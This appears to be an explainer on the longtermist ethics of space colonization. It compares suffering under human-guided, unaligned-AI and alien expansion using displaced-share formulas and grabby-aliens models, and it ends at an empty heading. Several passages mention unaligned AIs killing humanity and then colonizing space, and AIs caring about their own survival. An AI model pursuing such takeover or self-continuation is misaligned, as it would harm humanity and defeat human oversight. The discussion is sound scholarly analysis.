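# If Earth does not colonize space, who will? Other civilizations in comparisons of future suffering

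## What is being compared, and what did the early comparisons leave out?

Writers on the long-term future often ask whether it would be good or bad for life from Earth to spread through space. The question matters to them because a civilization that settled other star systems could last for billions of years and contain far more minds than have ever lived. Most of the happiness or suffering that anyone could still influence would therefore lie in such futures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* explicitly uses "a future with humanity" to mean one in which humans or their successors colonize space.

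For a long time, most of these writers compared a colonized universe with an empty one. But if we did not colonize space, alien civilizations, the AIs they build, or a later intelligent species on Earth might settle the same regions. If any of them would, Earth's choices affect who settles those regions more than whether anyone does.

### The futures in play

Earth-originating expansion is space colonization that starts from Earth, whoever directs it. In a human-guided expansion, people or their heavily modified or digital descendants ("post-humans") stay in control, probably with the help of an aligned AI, a powerful AI that pursues what its human makers value. An unaligned AI pursues something else. The standard example is a paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI would probably expand too, because almost any goal is easier to reach with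 more resources, and most resources are in space. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme future suffering, gives this reason in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016).

The remaining possibility is that nothing expands from Earth, because humanity dies out first or never leaves. Human extinction would not always have this result. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave space uncolonized, at least by anything from Earth, but an unaligned AI that killed everyone would probably go on to colonize it.

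Human survival does not guarantee a human-guided future either. Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), a starting point for much of the later discussion, argues that human values keep control only under demanding conditions. A unified authority has to hold off competition from agents that care only about growth, keep its goals stable while it redesigns itself, and answer to people who wanted humane outcomes in the first place. Tomasik doubts that all this is very likely.

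The expansion of the universe limits how much space is at stake. Because that expansion is accelerating, probes leaving Earth now could never catch up with galaxies beyond a certain distance. The region they could reach is called the reachable universe. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, by Tristan Cook, puts it at around 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe.

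Nobody has seen a sign of another civilization in that volume or beyond it. This is called the Fermi observation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It is evidence that expanding civilizations are not very common, since an early one nearby should have arrived or become visible by now. We can infer much less from it about civilizations that are far away or have yet to arise, and these could still reach the same galaxies before or after us.

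### Where the suffering would come from

Tomasik's essay describes several ways settled space could fill with suffering, including the spread of wild animals. Settlers might terraform planets (re-engineer them so that Earth life could live there) or send capsules of living things to barren worlds. Many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth. A planet stocked with insects and fish would repeat that pattern for as long as its ecosystem lasted. Tomasik does not think wild animals will be the main source of suffering, though, because digital minds need neither soil nor air. He expects human-level digital minds within a few hundred years at most, while terraforming would take thousands at least.

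A civilization that drew on the energy of whole stars could run enormous numbers of computer simulations, some detailed enough that the simulated creatures might feel pain. For instance, an AI trying to predict what sort of aliens it might meet could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, including the starvation and predation that evolution involves.

Suffering could also arise inside ordinary software. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding some of its actions and penalizing others. Suppose that some of these programs resemble the pain systems in animal brains closely enough to suffer, and that an AI runs trillions of them to manage its factories. Tomasik calls such processes suffering subroutines. The harm could occur without anyone intending it, as long as the programs were useful and nobody with power cared.

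The last two sources assume that computations can suffer, which no one can currently check. If they can suffer, they can presumably also be happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that an indifferent AI might create happy minds by accident as well as miserable ones. But it argues that what people value highly is complex and fragile, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as very good than as very bad, and accidents should be bad more often than good. This is a claim about proportions among possible minds, and there is no sample to test it on. I give it some weight, but not much.

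The sources of suffering differ somewhat between the futures. Humans might spread or simulate wildlife because they find nature beautiful. A paperclip maximizer would not find it beautiful, but it would still use science, engineering and labour, and the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines it using fleets of worker robots and supercomputers that simulate ancestral Earths. Tomasik expects some unaligned AIs to cause much more suffering than an aligned one and others to cause less. His later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), still treats the comparison as a question for further work. If nothing expands from Earth, wild animals may go on suffering here for hundreds of millions of years, other planets may hold suffering animals, and other colonizers may do any of the things described above.

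### How much the suffering counts

Two people can agree on every fact about these futures and still rank them differently. Classical utilitarianism subtracts suffering from happiness, unit for unit, and its usual total form also counts creating a new happy being as a gain. Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. In some versions, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, while in others it takes a great deal.

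The Center on Long-Term Risk expresses the difference as an exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes, by one's own values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Its example is a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones, or ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. A classical utilitarian who considers the happy and unhappy lives equally intense would regard this future as overwhelmingly good. Someone whose exchange rate was a hundred billion to one would prefer that this future never happened. Both could call the event a suffering risk, or s-risk, which *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) defines as an outcome that brings severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

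People who weigh happiness against suffering differently therefore need different evidence before they welcome colonization. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is probably above one, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. It adds that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely but very good futures, so the median future looks worse than the average. Some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) had privately suggested a ratio of a million to one, which the Center considers far too high.

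Even without giving suffering special priority, the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a simple model in which today's mix of humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreads into space. When they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, the result was positive, because happy humans and post-humans dominated. When they weighted it by the square root of that number, small animals counted for more and the result turned negative. They have low confidence in several of the model's other assumptions, and say that changing these could flip the sign again.

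### Tomasik's 70%

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70% chance that human or post-human colonization of space would add more suffering than it removed. This is his personal judgement, not the result of a model. He reaches it by going through the ways colonization might reduce suffering and finding, for most of them, a counterpart that would increase it at least as much.

The philosopher David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but sees little reason to count on it. Nobody has found alien animals, and any that exist might not be sentient in a way we would recognize. Environmentalists might also insist on leaving their habitats alone. We do know that Earth's animals are sentient, and scattering capsules of life is easier than building machines to look after it.

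His more general argument is about energy, and it would apply even if every planet were full of suffering animals and humanity were committed to helping them. Life on a planet uses a tiny part of its star's output. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A civilization that captured most of its star's light could run vastly more computation than biology does now, and total suffering would rise unless that computation contained exceedingly little suffering per unit of energy. This seems to me the best part of the case, though it depends entirely on the assumption that more than a tiny fraction of the new computation could involve suffering.

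The estimate has a narrower scope than its frequent use as shorthand for pessimism about space would suggest:

- It concerns suffering alone. Tomasik accepts that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too, and notes that some people think this outweighs the harm.
- It assumes that humans or post-humans are in charge. He discusses an unaligned AI separately.
- It leaves out compromise, by which he means bargains where those who want to colonize space agree to guard against suffering in return for support.

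The probability also concerns only the direction of the effect, not its size. Suppose colonization had a 70% chance of adding one unit of suffering and a 30% chance of removing five. The expected effect would be a reduction of 0.8 units, even though an increase was more likely. Tomasik does think that some discoveries might let an advanced civilization prevent suffering on a vast scale, so his own view allows for this possibility.

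Tomasik allows for alien life when he makes the estimate. He considers alien animals that humans might rescue and alien civilizations that humans might persuade to run kinder simulations. At this point, though, he sets aside the possibility that an alien civilization would take over the galaxies humans left alone. The baseline in these comparisons, which matters most for what follows, is therefore "empty space" in the sense of space that nobody else would colonize.

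Others also assumed that space would stay empty without humanity. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares working to prevent extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, a few of them wonderful and some horrific, and advises people with suffering-focused values to make the tickets safer instead of buying more. The analogy fails if another civilization would colonize the same space, because then declining our ticket does not keep that space free of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are unusually open about the assumption, saying halfway through their article that they had "tacitly assumed the universe without humanity is and stays empty", and then dropping it.

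### How the other colonizers entered

Tomasik had raised the issue himself later in the same essay. He asks what would change if aliens were certain to colonize our region in our absence, and finds the case against human colonization less obvious in that scenario. He also works out how probable alien colonization would have to be for human colonization to be the lesser evil. The exact date of this passage is unclear because he began the essay in December 2011, revised it heavily in 2012 and 2013, and last updated it in July 2019. Later work cites the essay under different years.

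Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, on 9 December 2018, according to the site's index page *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. It extended the comparison beyond extraterrestrials to include a later species on Earth and an AI that had wiped out its human makers. It also added the claim that pessimists about human colonization should shift their views more than optimists, because pessimists should expect the alternatives to be even worse.

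Researchers next estimated how much space other civilizations would take. Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, posted on 15 February 2019, combined the Fermi observation with anthropic reasoning, which concerns what we should conclude or do given that we exist at all. It gave numbers for the fraction of the space Earth would claim that other colonizers would eventually claim if Earth did not. I will call this fraction the displaced share, f. Cook's report of April 2022 modelled grabby civilizations, which expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they hold, and showed how much the answer depends on the anthropic theory one adopts.

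By 2023, prominent philosophers of the long-term future were discussing the point. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) quotes an exchange in which Toby Ord gave William MacAskill two reasons for not having addressed it explicitly. He thought it more likely that we are alone in the region we can affect, and he found it unclear which model of several interacting civilizations to use.

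*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, part of a series Maxime Riché posted in February and March 2025, splits the problem into two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that other civilizations would take most of the resources Earth's would have taken. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that Earth's civilization would do about as much good with each unit of resources as the others. If both hold, it matters little whether Earth's civilization exists, and much more what it would be like. Riché objects that earlier work concentrated on how common other civilizations are and barely addressed their relative value.

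The second quantity, the value per unit of space (u), is how good or bad it is, on a given moral view, for a given colonizer to hold one unit of space. It can differ between human-guided expansion (u_H), an unaligned AI from Earth (u_U) and other colonizers (u_A). On a strongly suffering-focused view, all three are likely to be negative, and the question is which colonizer would be least bad.

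## How does the calculation change if someone else would colonize instead?

The displaced share (f) and the value per unit of space (u) combine into a formula for how much difference an expansion from Earth would make.

### The net effect of an expansion

Suppose an expansion from Earth would claim a volume of space V. Its value per unit of volume, u_i, is u_H if humans guide the expansion and u_U if an unaligned AI runs it. Empty space counts as zero, so the expansion is worth V·u_i.

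If nothing expands from Earth, other colonizers take the displaced share of that volume, which is worth V·f·u_A in their hands, and the rest stays empty. Subtracting this gives the net effect of the expansion:

V·u_i − V·f·u_A = V(u_i − f·u_A)

When f is 0, the comparison is with empty space, as before. When f is 1, others would have colonized all the space that Earth's expansion settles, so all that matters is whether Earth's colonizers are better or worse than the ones they keep out.

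Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* has the same formula in different notation, sp(v − qa), with an extra factor p. Here s is the volume, p is the chance that life on Earth survives long enough to expand, q is the displaced share, and v and a are the values of one unit of space controlled by Earth's civilization and by an alien one. Finnveden also uses f, but for the fraction of Earth-like planets that produce an intergalactic civilization. His v covers whatever Earth sends out, so if we don't know whether humans or an unaligned AI will be in charge, v is the average of u_H and u_U, weighted by how likely each is.

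His figure for the displaced share is 0.64. For someone who expects a good future, Earth's expansion is then worth only 36% of what it would be worth if space were otherwise empty, provided aliens would do as much good as Earth with each unit. If they would do half as much good, it is worth 68%. If they would do as much harm as Earth would do good, it is worth 164%, because it would also prevent some of that harm.

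V covers only the galaxies that Earth's probes would reach before anyone else's, because Finnveden assumes that whoever gets to a galaxy first keeps it. He estimates that this is about 5% of the space they could reach, on average. V changes the size of every result proportionally but not whether it is good or bad, so the examples below treat V as 1 for simplicity.

The average of f should be weighted by V, because the two vary together. Where civilizations are more common, Earth gets less space, and others would have taken more of it anyway. Suppose a crowded universe and a sparse one are equally likely. In the crowded one, Earth gets 1 unit of space, which others would otherwise have taken. In the sparse one, it gets 10 units, which nobody else would have reached. The unweighted average of f is 0.5. But Earth can expect 5.5 units, of which only 0.5 would have gone to others, so the right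 f for the formula is 0.5/5.5, or about 0.09.

Finnveden's 64% is an average of this kind, weighted by volume. At his median estimate of how common civilizations are, Earth gets only 0.5% of the space within its reach, and other civilizations would eventually have reached almost all of it. The average is lower because universes with few civilizations, though less likely, contain most of the space that Earth could get.

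The formula makes several simplifications:

- It treats value as proportional to volume. Finnveden points out that this would not suit someone who cared more about humanity's first thousand galaxies than about the next two thousand.
- It ignores timing. In *Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* (2025), Riché notes that resources may decay before later colonizers arrive. Strictly, f should be the share of Earth's usable resources that others would recover, and decay lowers it.
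- It treats Earth's choice as independent of everyone else's. Tomasik suggests that if humans stay at home, this may make it slightly more likely that civilizations which reason as we do also stay at home. That would lower f as well, but he thinks the effect is probably weak.

Riché also gives a reason to raise f that applies even if there are no aliens. Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve here and expand, in which case the only loss would come from the delay.

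### Tomasik's thresholds

Tomasik's calculation of when human colonization becomes the lesser evil uses P for the probability that aliens would colonize our region if we did not. P equals f under the simplifying assumption that aliens would take either all of the space or none of it.

For the sake of argument, he supposed that colonization guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonization by random aliens 1 unit. The values are then −0.5 and −1. If Earth's inhabitants stay at home, the expected value is −1·P, so human colonization is better when

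−0.5 > −P, which means P > 0.5.

The calculation assumes that humans would stay in control, which Tomasik doubts. He therefore added a probability Q that competitive pressures or a "rogue" (unaligned) AI would control Earth's expansion, and assumed that the result would be as harmful as colonization by random aliens. The expected value of Earth's expansion becomes −1·Q − 0.5·(1 − Q). With Q = 0.5 this is −0.75, so expansion from Earth is better only if P exceeds 0.75.

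For any value of Q, the same steps give a threshold for P of (1 + Q)/2. If humans had only a 20% chance of keeping control, P would have to exceed 0.9. Tomasik suspects that Q = 0.5 is too low, given how often dominant powers on Earth have changed. He also finds it hard to be more than 75% confident that aliens would come, though he mentions an argument that the probability is quite high. These estimates lean against expansion, but he says a main reason he remains unsure whether colonization from Earth would be good or bad is that such calculations depend on their assumptions.

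One feature of that version is lopsided. Earth runs the risk of a rogue AI, while the aliens get a flat −1 whatever happens to them. Aliens might lose control of their AIs too. So in his last version both have the same chance Q of doing so, and colonization by a rogue AI, wherever it comes from, has the value H. Tomasik calls H a harm, but it enters the sums as a value, so an AI that causes suffering has a negative H. Expansion from Earth is now worth

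H·Q − 0.5·(1 − Q),

and leaving the space to aliens is worth

P·(H·Q − 1·(1 − Q)).

With Q = 0.5, doubling both sides shows that expansion from Earth is better when H − 0.5 > P(H − 1). For any rogue AI that does harm, H − 1 is negative, so dividing by it flips the inequality:

P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1)

| Value of a rogue AI's colonization (H) | Aliens must be at least this likely to come (P) |
|---|---|
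| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.83 |
| −10 | 0.95 |

The threshold rises as rogue AIs get worse. In this version, rogue AIs end up controlling half of all expansions, whether human or alien. If rogue AIs are terrible, they account for nearly all of the expected suffering in both cases, so the difference between kinder humans and crueller aliens hardly matters. Expansion from Earth then makes sense only if someone else would almost certainly colonize anyway. Even if rogue AIs cause no suffering, the threshold is still 0.5. It falls below that only if they reduce suffering on balance, for example by wiping out wild animals on other planets while causing little suffering themselves.

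All of these cases assume that humans would be kinder colonizers than aliens. Tomasik finds that plausible but thinks the reverse might be true, since minds that humans created might be closer to what we regard as capable of suffering.

### When every colonizer does harm

Tomasik's thresholds depend on the particular harms he chose, but the formula gives a more general condition. If u_i and u_A are both negative, the net effect of an expansion from Earth is positive when u_i > f·u_A. This means the others must do more than 1/f times as much harm per unit of space as Earth's colonizers would.

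Finnveden writes that, for people who are pessimistic about the future or prioritize reducing suffering, displacing aliens could make space colonization positive if colonization by aliens is more than 1.4 times as bad as colonization from Earth. His figure of 64% for the displaced share implies a higher threshold of about 1.56 (1/0.64). The difference probably comes from rounding, since the summary at the top of his post puts the share at around 70%, which gives about 1.43 (1/0.7).

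| Displaced share (f) | How many times as bad the others must be |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.64 | 1.56 |
| 0.70 | 1.43 |
| 0.84 | 1.19 |

Finnveden's estimate of the displaced share ranged from roughly 50% to roughly 80% depending on his assumptions, which would put the bar between 2 and 1.25. The 84% in the table is Riché's best guess. Both estimates depend on disputed rules for reasoning from our own existence.

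The condition applies to whatever Earth would send out, which may not be the human-guided expansion people hope for. In Tomasik's first case, the aliens are twice as bad as the humans, which meets the condition at any f above 0.5. If an unaligned AI has an even chance of taking control, the average harm from Earth's expansion rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The aliens are then only 1.33 times as bad, which meets the condition if f is 84% but not if it is 64%.

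Finnveden cautions that one would have to be confident in his assumptions and the accuracy of his results. He refers readers to Tomasik and to Brauner and Grosse-Holz on whether aliens are likely to be that much worse.

### Aligned against unaligned AI

So far the alternative to an expansion from Earth has been no expansion from Earth. The alternative to an aligned AI may instead be an unaligned one that also expands. Suppose that the two would claim the same volume. The net effect of each, relative to no expansion from Earth, is:

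- aligned AI: V(u_H − f·u_A)
- unaligned AI: V(u_U − f·u_A)

Subtracting the unaligned AI's net effect from the aligned AI's gives

V(u_H − u_U).

Both f and u_A have dropped out because either AI would keep other colonizers out of the same space, so whatever those colonizers would have done there happens in neither future. Two people who agree about u_H and u_U should therefore agree on how much better the aligned AI is, even if one is certain that aliens would fill every galaxy and the other is certain that nobody else exists.

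This holds whatever moral view the values come from, and whether they are positive or negative. It also holds if unsettled space has a nonzero value, for example because it contains wild animals whose lives make each unit worth w. The net effect of an expansion is then V(u_i − f·u_A − (1 − f)·w), and the new term cancels just as the old one did.

Finnveden reaches the same conclusion by asking what it is worth to raise v, the value of each unit of space that Earth's civilization holds. Raising v by one unit is worth sp, regardless of q. His example of work that raises v is AI alignment. Raising p, the chance that Earth's civilization survives to expand, is worth s(v − qa) per unit, which does depend on the other civilizations.

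Tomasik's calculation doesn't show this difference because his Q averages the good and bad kinds of expansion into one number before comparing it with the aliens. In the formula with Q, the net effect is V((1 − Q)·u_H + Q·u_U − f·u_A). Lowering Q by ten percentage points improves the net effect by 0.1·V(u_H − u_U), however many aliens there are, but whether the net effect is positive or negative still depends on f.

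### A worked example

The table applies the net-effect formula at four values of f. The harms are 0.5 for an aligned AI, 1 for an unaligned AI and 1 for other colonizers, as in Tomasik's second case, and V is 1. Finnveden estimates the displaced share at 0.64 and Riché at 0.84, but the results are this reference's own calculations.

| | f = 0 | f = 0.64 | f = 0.84 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | −0.50 | +0.14 | +0.34 | +0.50 |
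| Unaligned AI | −1.00 | −0.36 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| Even gamble between the two | −0.75 | −0.11 | +0.09 | +0.25 |
| Gap between aligned and unaligned | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A plus sign here means less suffering than there would otherwise have been, not a happy future. With an aligned AI at f = 0.64, the space contains 0.5 units of suffering instead of 0.64. A suffering-focused person could therefore oppose an aligned AI's expansion if f were 0 and favour it at either published estimate, without changing their view of what that expansion would be like.

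The unaligned AI's net effect is never above zero, because it does as much harm per unit as the colonizers it keeps out and also fills space that would have stayed empty. This assumes that it is exactly as bad as they are. If its harm per unit were 0.8, its net effect would be −0.16 at f = 0.64 and +0.04 at f = 0.84, so even an unaligned AI's expansion could be better than none.

The choice of f matters most for the even gamble, which is slightly bad at f = 0.64, neutral at 0.75 (Tomasik's threshold), and slightly good at 0.84. Small changes in the assumed harms can also reverse the result. At f = 0.84, raising the harm of the aligned AI from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the gamble from +0.09 to −0.01. Nobody can estimate these harms nearly that precisely, so an argument that expansion from Earth is good or bad overall should not persuade anyone if it depends on the difference between 64% and 84%.

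The gap of 0.5 is more robust because it depends on only two uncertain numbers. The same change to the aligned AI's harm would shrink the gap to 0.3, but it would still favour the aligned AI at every value of f.

### If the two AIs would not claim the same space

The cancellation requires the aligned and the unaligned AI to claim the same volume of space, but they might not. Humans might choose to leave some galaxies alone, for instance, or an unaligned AI might start later or spread less far.

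Suppose that the unaligned AI would claim a volume V_U, and that the aligned AI would claim all of this and an extra volume E besides. The difference between their net effects is then

V_U(u_H − u_U) + E(u_H − f·u_A),

where f in the last term is the share of the extra space that others would take. On the space that both would claim, f cancels as before. On the extra space the real alternative to the aligned AI is no expansion from Earth, so the net-effect formula applies there. With the harms from the worked example, and an unaligned AI that claims only 80% as much space, the aligned AI's advantage is 0.30 if f is 0, 0.43 if f is 0.64 and 0.47 if f is 0.84. The number of other colonizers matters again, though going from one published estimate to the other changes the advantage by only 0.04.

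A difference in the chances of expanding at all could matter more. If c_H and c_U are the probabilities that an aligned and an unaligned AI would expand once in control, the difference between their expected net effects is

V[c_H(u_H − f·u_A) − c_U(u_U − f·u_A)].

In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, Riché gives reasons to think that c_U is well below 1. Destroying humanity takes less capability than also surviving afterwards, so the first AI able to kill everyone might not be able to keep itself running. Developers may also train AIs not to care about their own survival or long-term influence, although he concedes that this training may not have worked on a misaligned AI. In his numerical comparisons he sets c_U at 0.5 and c_H at 1.

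These probabilities make a large difference to the worked example. If f is 0, the two AIs are equal, because the unaligned one does twice as much harm but only half as often. The aligned AI is better by 0.32 at f = 0.64 and by 0.42 at f = 0.84, because when an unaligned AI fails to expand, others mostly fill the space and cause suffering there.

Riché's own model starts from a more hopeful view, and there the presence of other colonizers has the opposite effect. He gives an aligned expansion from Earth the value 1 and an unaligned one the value 0. If nothing expands from Earth, the value is C, which is what alien civilizations would achieve with the resources they recovered. The expected total is

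U = S·(A|S) + (1 − S)·C,

where S is the chance that Earth produces a spacefaring civilization and A|S is the chance that such a civilization is aligned. He sets C at 75% of A|S. This assumes that others would recover 84% of the resources and get about 90% as much value from each unit of them as Earth's civilization would on average.

In his optimistic scenario, an AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. S is then 0.75, A|S is two thirds, and C is 0.5. An aligned AI produces a value of 1. An unaligned AI produces an expected value of 0.25, because half the time it stays at home and aliens colonize the space instead, achieving a value of 0.5. The aligned AI's advantage is therefore 0.75, compared with 1 if the space would otherwise stay empty.

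Whether other colonizers increase or reduce an aligned AI's advantage depends here on u_A. If an unaligned AI is less likely to expand than humans with an aligned AI, it leaves space to other colonizers more often. Someone who expects those colonizers to do good should therefore consider an unaligned AI somewhat less bad, and someone who expects them to cause suffering should consider it worse. Both effects would reverse if humans with an aligned AI were less likely to expand.

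Riché also considers changes that leave S fixed and raise only A|S, so that an expansion that would have been unaligned becomes aligned. The value of such a change does not depend on C, because other civilizations get the same amount of space either way.

The cancellation therefore holds more closely in practice the closer the chances of expansion, c_U and c_H, are to each other. If c_U were 0.9 and c_H were 1, the aligned AI's advantage in the worked example would be 0.46 at f = 0.64 and 0.48 at f = 0.84, so an error in the displaced share would hardly matter. The same error matters a good deal more at Riché's c_U of 0.5, and nobody has a reliable way to choose between the two values.

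## How much of the space within Earth's reach would others claim?

The same kind of model gives both the volume V that Earth would claim and the displaced share f. A researcher estimates when and where expanding civilizations will appear, lets each spread outward, and records which one reaches each galaxy first. The researcher then removes Earth from the model to see which of Earth's galaxies another civilization would have reached later.

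Most of the discussion relies on three such models. Finnveden's 2019 model produced the 64% figure. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, introduced the concept of grabby civilizations and fitted a simple model of them to astronomical and geological data. Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk extends theirs.

### From planets to expanding civilizations

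Each model starts with the rate at which habitable planets form. Star formation peaked a few billion years after the Big Bang and has fallen since. Finnveden puts the peak of planet formation about two billion years after the peak of star formation, because rocky planets need heavy elements that earlier stars had to make. Hanson and colleagues put the peak for habitable systems much later, 12 billion years after the Big Bang, or about 1.8 billion years ago, because exploding stars would often have sterilized planets in the early universe. Cook uses Hanson's curve and adds a separate factor for how hostile the early universe was to complex life.

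The next factor, the chance that a planet produces a civilization, is by far the least certain. Finnveden multiplies three probabilities: that life starts, that it becomes intelligent, and that the resulting civilization sends probes to other galaxies. For the first, he begins with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, wide enough to allow for life on nearly every planet or almost none. He treats timing separately, assuming that civilizations appear about 4.55 billion years after their planet forms, as ours did, give or take a billion years, and never before 2 billion or after 8 billion.

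The timing in the other two models comes from the theory of hard steps, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. In this theory, evolution must pass through several improbable stages in order, each of which would on average take far longer than a planet stays habitable, so nearly all planets fail to complete them. The chance that a planet completes n such steps within a time T is proportional to T^n. A planet that stays habitable twice as long therefore has twice the chance if there is one hard step, and 64 times the chance if there are six.

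The same mathematics describes cancer. A cell turns cancerous only after several rare mutations, each of which would take longer than a lifetime on average. But a human body has about 3 × 10^13 cells, and around 40% of people develop cancer. Similarly, civilizations could be extremely unlikely on any one planet and still arise many times in a large universe.

Hanson and colleagues estimate n from the theory's prediction that, on the rare planets that succeed, the hard steps tend to divide the habitable period into roughly equal intervals, however difficult each step was. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of these remain, which suggests about four steps, but life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible. Two data points that disagree by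 a factor of three are weak evidence, and Cook leaves the number of steps open. He also allows for "try-once" steps, such as having the right composition, which a planet passes or fails permanently.

### The race to each galaxy

Finnveden assumes that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light, based on Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's estimates of what future technology could achieve. The expansion of the universe would gradually slow a probe relative to the galaxies around it, to 56% of light speed after 10 billion years. He therefore assumes that probes stop every 300 million years to gather energy, then accelerate back to full speed.

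The earlier a civilization sets out, the more space it can reach. Compared with the volume that Earth can reach now, a civilization that set out 5 billion years ago could reach 2.7 times as much, and one that sets out 10 billion years from now will reach only 15% as much. Eventually, cosmic expansion will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nobody can travel beyond their own group.

Finnveden's simulation covers a sphere containing about 400 billion galaxies, which he represents with about 100,000 points. It runs from the Big Bang to about 60 billion years later. At each time step, every point has a small chance of producing an expanding civilization, which then spreads in all directions. He records when a civilization first reaches each point and compares this with when Earth's probes would get there, which gives him V and f.

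Hanson and colleagues simulate a similar race but do not calculate a displaced share. Their simulated civilizations expand until they meet and fill all of space, which would make f equal to 1 if taken literally. This result depends on a simplified formula for cosmic expansion, under which a steadily advancing frontier can reach anywhere given enough time. The real expansion is accelerating, so if civilizations are rare enough, some galaxies will stay out of everyone's reach. The paper is therefore more useful for estimating how near and how soon other civilizations might be than for estimating f.

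All three models also use the Fermi observation. Finnveden uses it to set an upper limit on how common expanding civilizations can be. Hanson and colleagues use it to estimate how fast such civilizations expand. If aliens expanded slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and we should see huge altered regions in the sky. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so any region we could see would probably have engulfed Earth already, and we would not be here to look. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

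We could see no sign of other civilizations even if they already control much of the universe. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby (rapidly expanding) civilizations already control 40–50% of all space, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

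| | Finnveden | Hanson and colleagues | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from planet to civilization | About 4.55 billion years, as on Earth | About six hard steps | Hard steps, number uncertain, plus try-once steps |
| Speed of expansion | 80% of light speed | Over half of light speed, inferred from the empty sky | Uncertain, with a starting median of 50% |
| Fraction of civilizations that expand | Uncertain | One in R, with R left open | Uncertain, but at least 1% |
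| Space that nobody reaches | Possible | None | Possible |

### How density determines the displaced share

A simple case shows how f depends on the number of civilizations. Suppose that, on average, λ other civilizations could reach a given point in space, and that they arise independently of each other. The probability that none of them does is e^(−λ), so someone reaches the point with probability

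1 − e^(−λ).

This gives 39% for λ = 0.5, 63% for λ = 1 and 86% for λ = 2. It is only an illustration, but Cook uses the same form for the share of space that is still unclaimed at time t:

g(t) = exp(−∫ rate(b) · vol(b, t) db).

Here rate(b) is how often expanding civilizations appear per unit of space at time b, and vol(b, t) is the volume that one starting at b would cover by time t. The integral adds up the civilizations that could have arrived by time t, so it serves as λ.

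Only civilizations that would arrive at a point after Earth count toward f. Any that would arrive earlier would claim the point before Earth could, which reduces V instead. The table extends the illustration with the assumption that, at a typical point, as many other civilizations would arrive before Earth as after it.

| Average number of others arriving after Earth, and also before it | Earth arrives first at | Others would later take (f) |
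|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Real galaxies differ from this because Earth has a better chance of being first at the near ones, but the pattern is still instructive. A fiftyfold increase in density takes f from 10% to over 99%, and estimates of the density differ by far more than that, so f should be close to 0 or close to 1 in most possible worlds. Cook also finds that only a narrow band of combinations leaves space partly filled when he varies the number and difficulty of the hard steps. A figure like 64% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about whether f is close to 0 or close to 1, rather than a prediction that others will take about two thirds of Earth's galaxies.

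Finnveden's median case, in which Earth gets only 0.5% of the space within its reach, resembles the last row of the table. At higher densities of civilizations, f hardly changes, but V keeps shrinking.

Cook describes two worlds in detail. The one in which observations like ours are most likely has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in each volume the size of the observable universe. They already hold 22% of that volume and expand at 80% of the speed of light, but their light has not reached us and probably won't for another 1.5 billion years. An expansion from Earth would get about 0.1% of its future light cone, which is everything that a signal travelling at light speed from Earth could ever reach. Probes at 80% of light speed could reach only about half of that region (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so Earth would get nearer 0.2% of what its probes could reach. This share would still include the whole Laniakea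 Supercluster, with at least 100,000 galaxies.

A total utilitarian would give the other world a lot of weight in decisions, because Earth's choices affect so much space there. That world has about 150 grabby civilizations in the same volume, or about seven in a volume the size of the reachable universe. Earth gets 31% of its future light cone, about 49% of what it would get with no competitors. The median date at which aliens become visible from Earth is 20 billion years from now.

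Going by the simple illustration, f would be close to 1 in the crowded world and perhaps about a half in the sparser one. Earth's volume differs much more between the two, by a factor of about 300. The choice between worlds like these therefore affects both numbers in the net-effect formula, and it depends on how to average over them, which is disputed.

### Speed and timing

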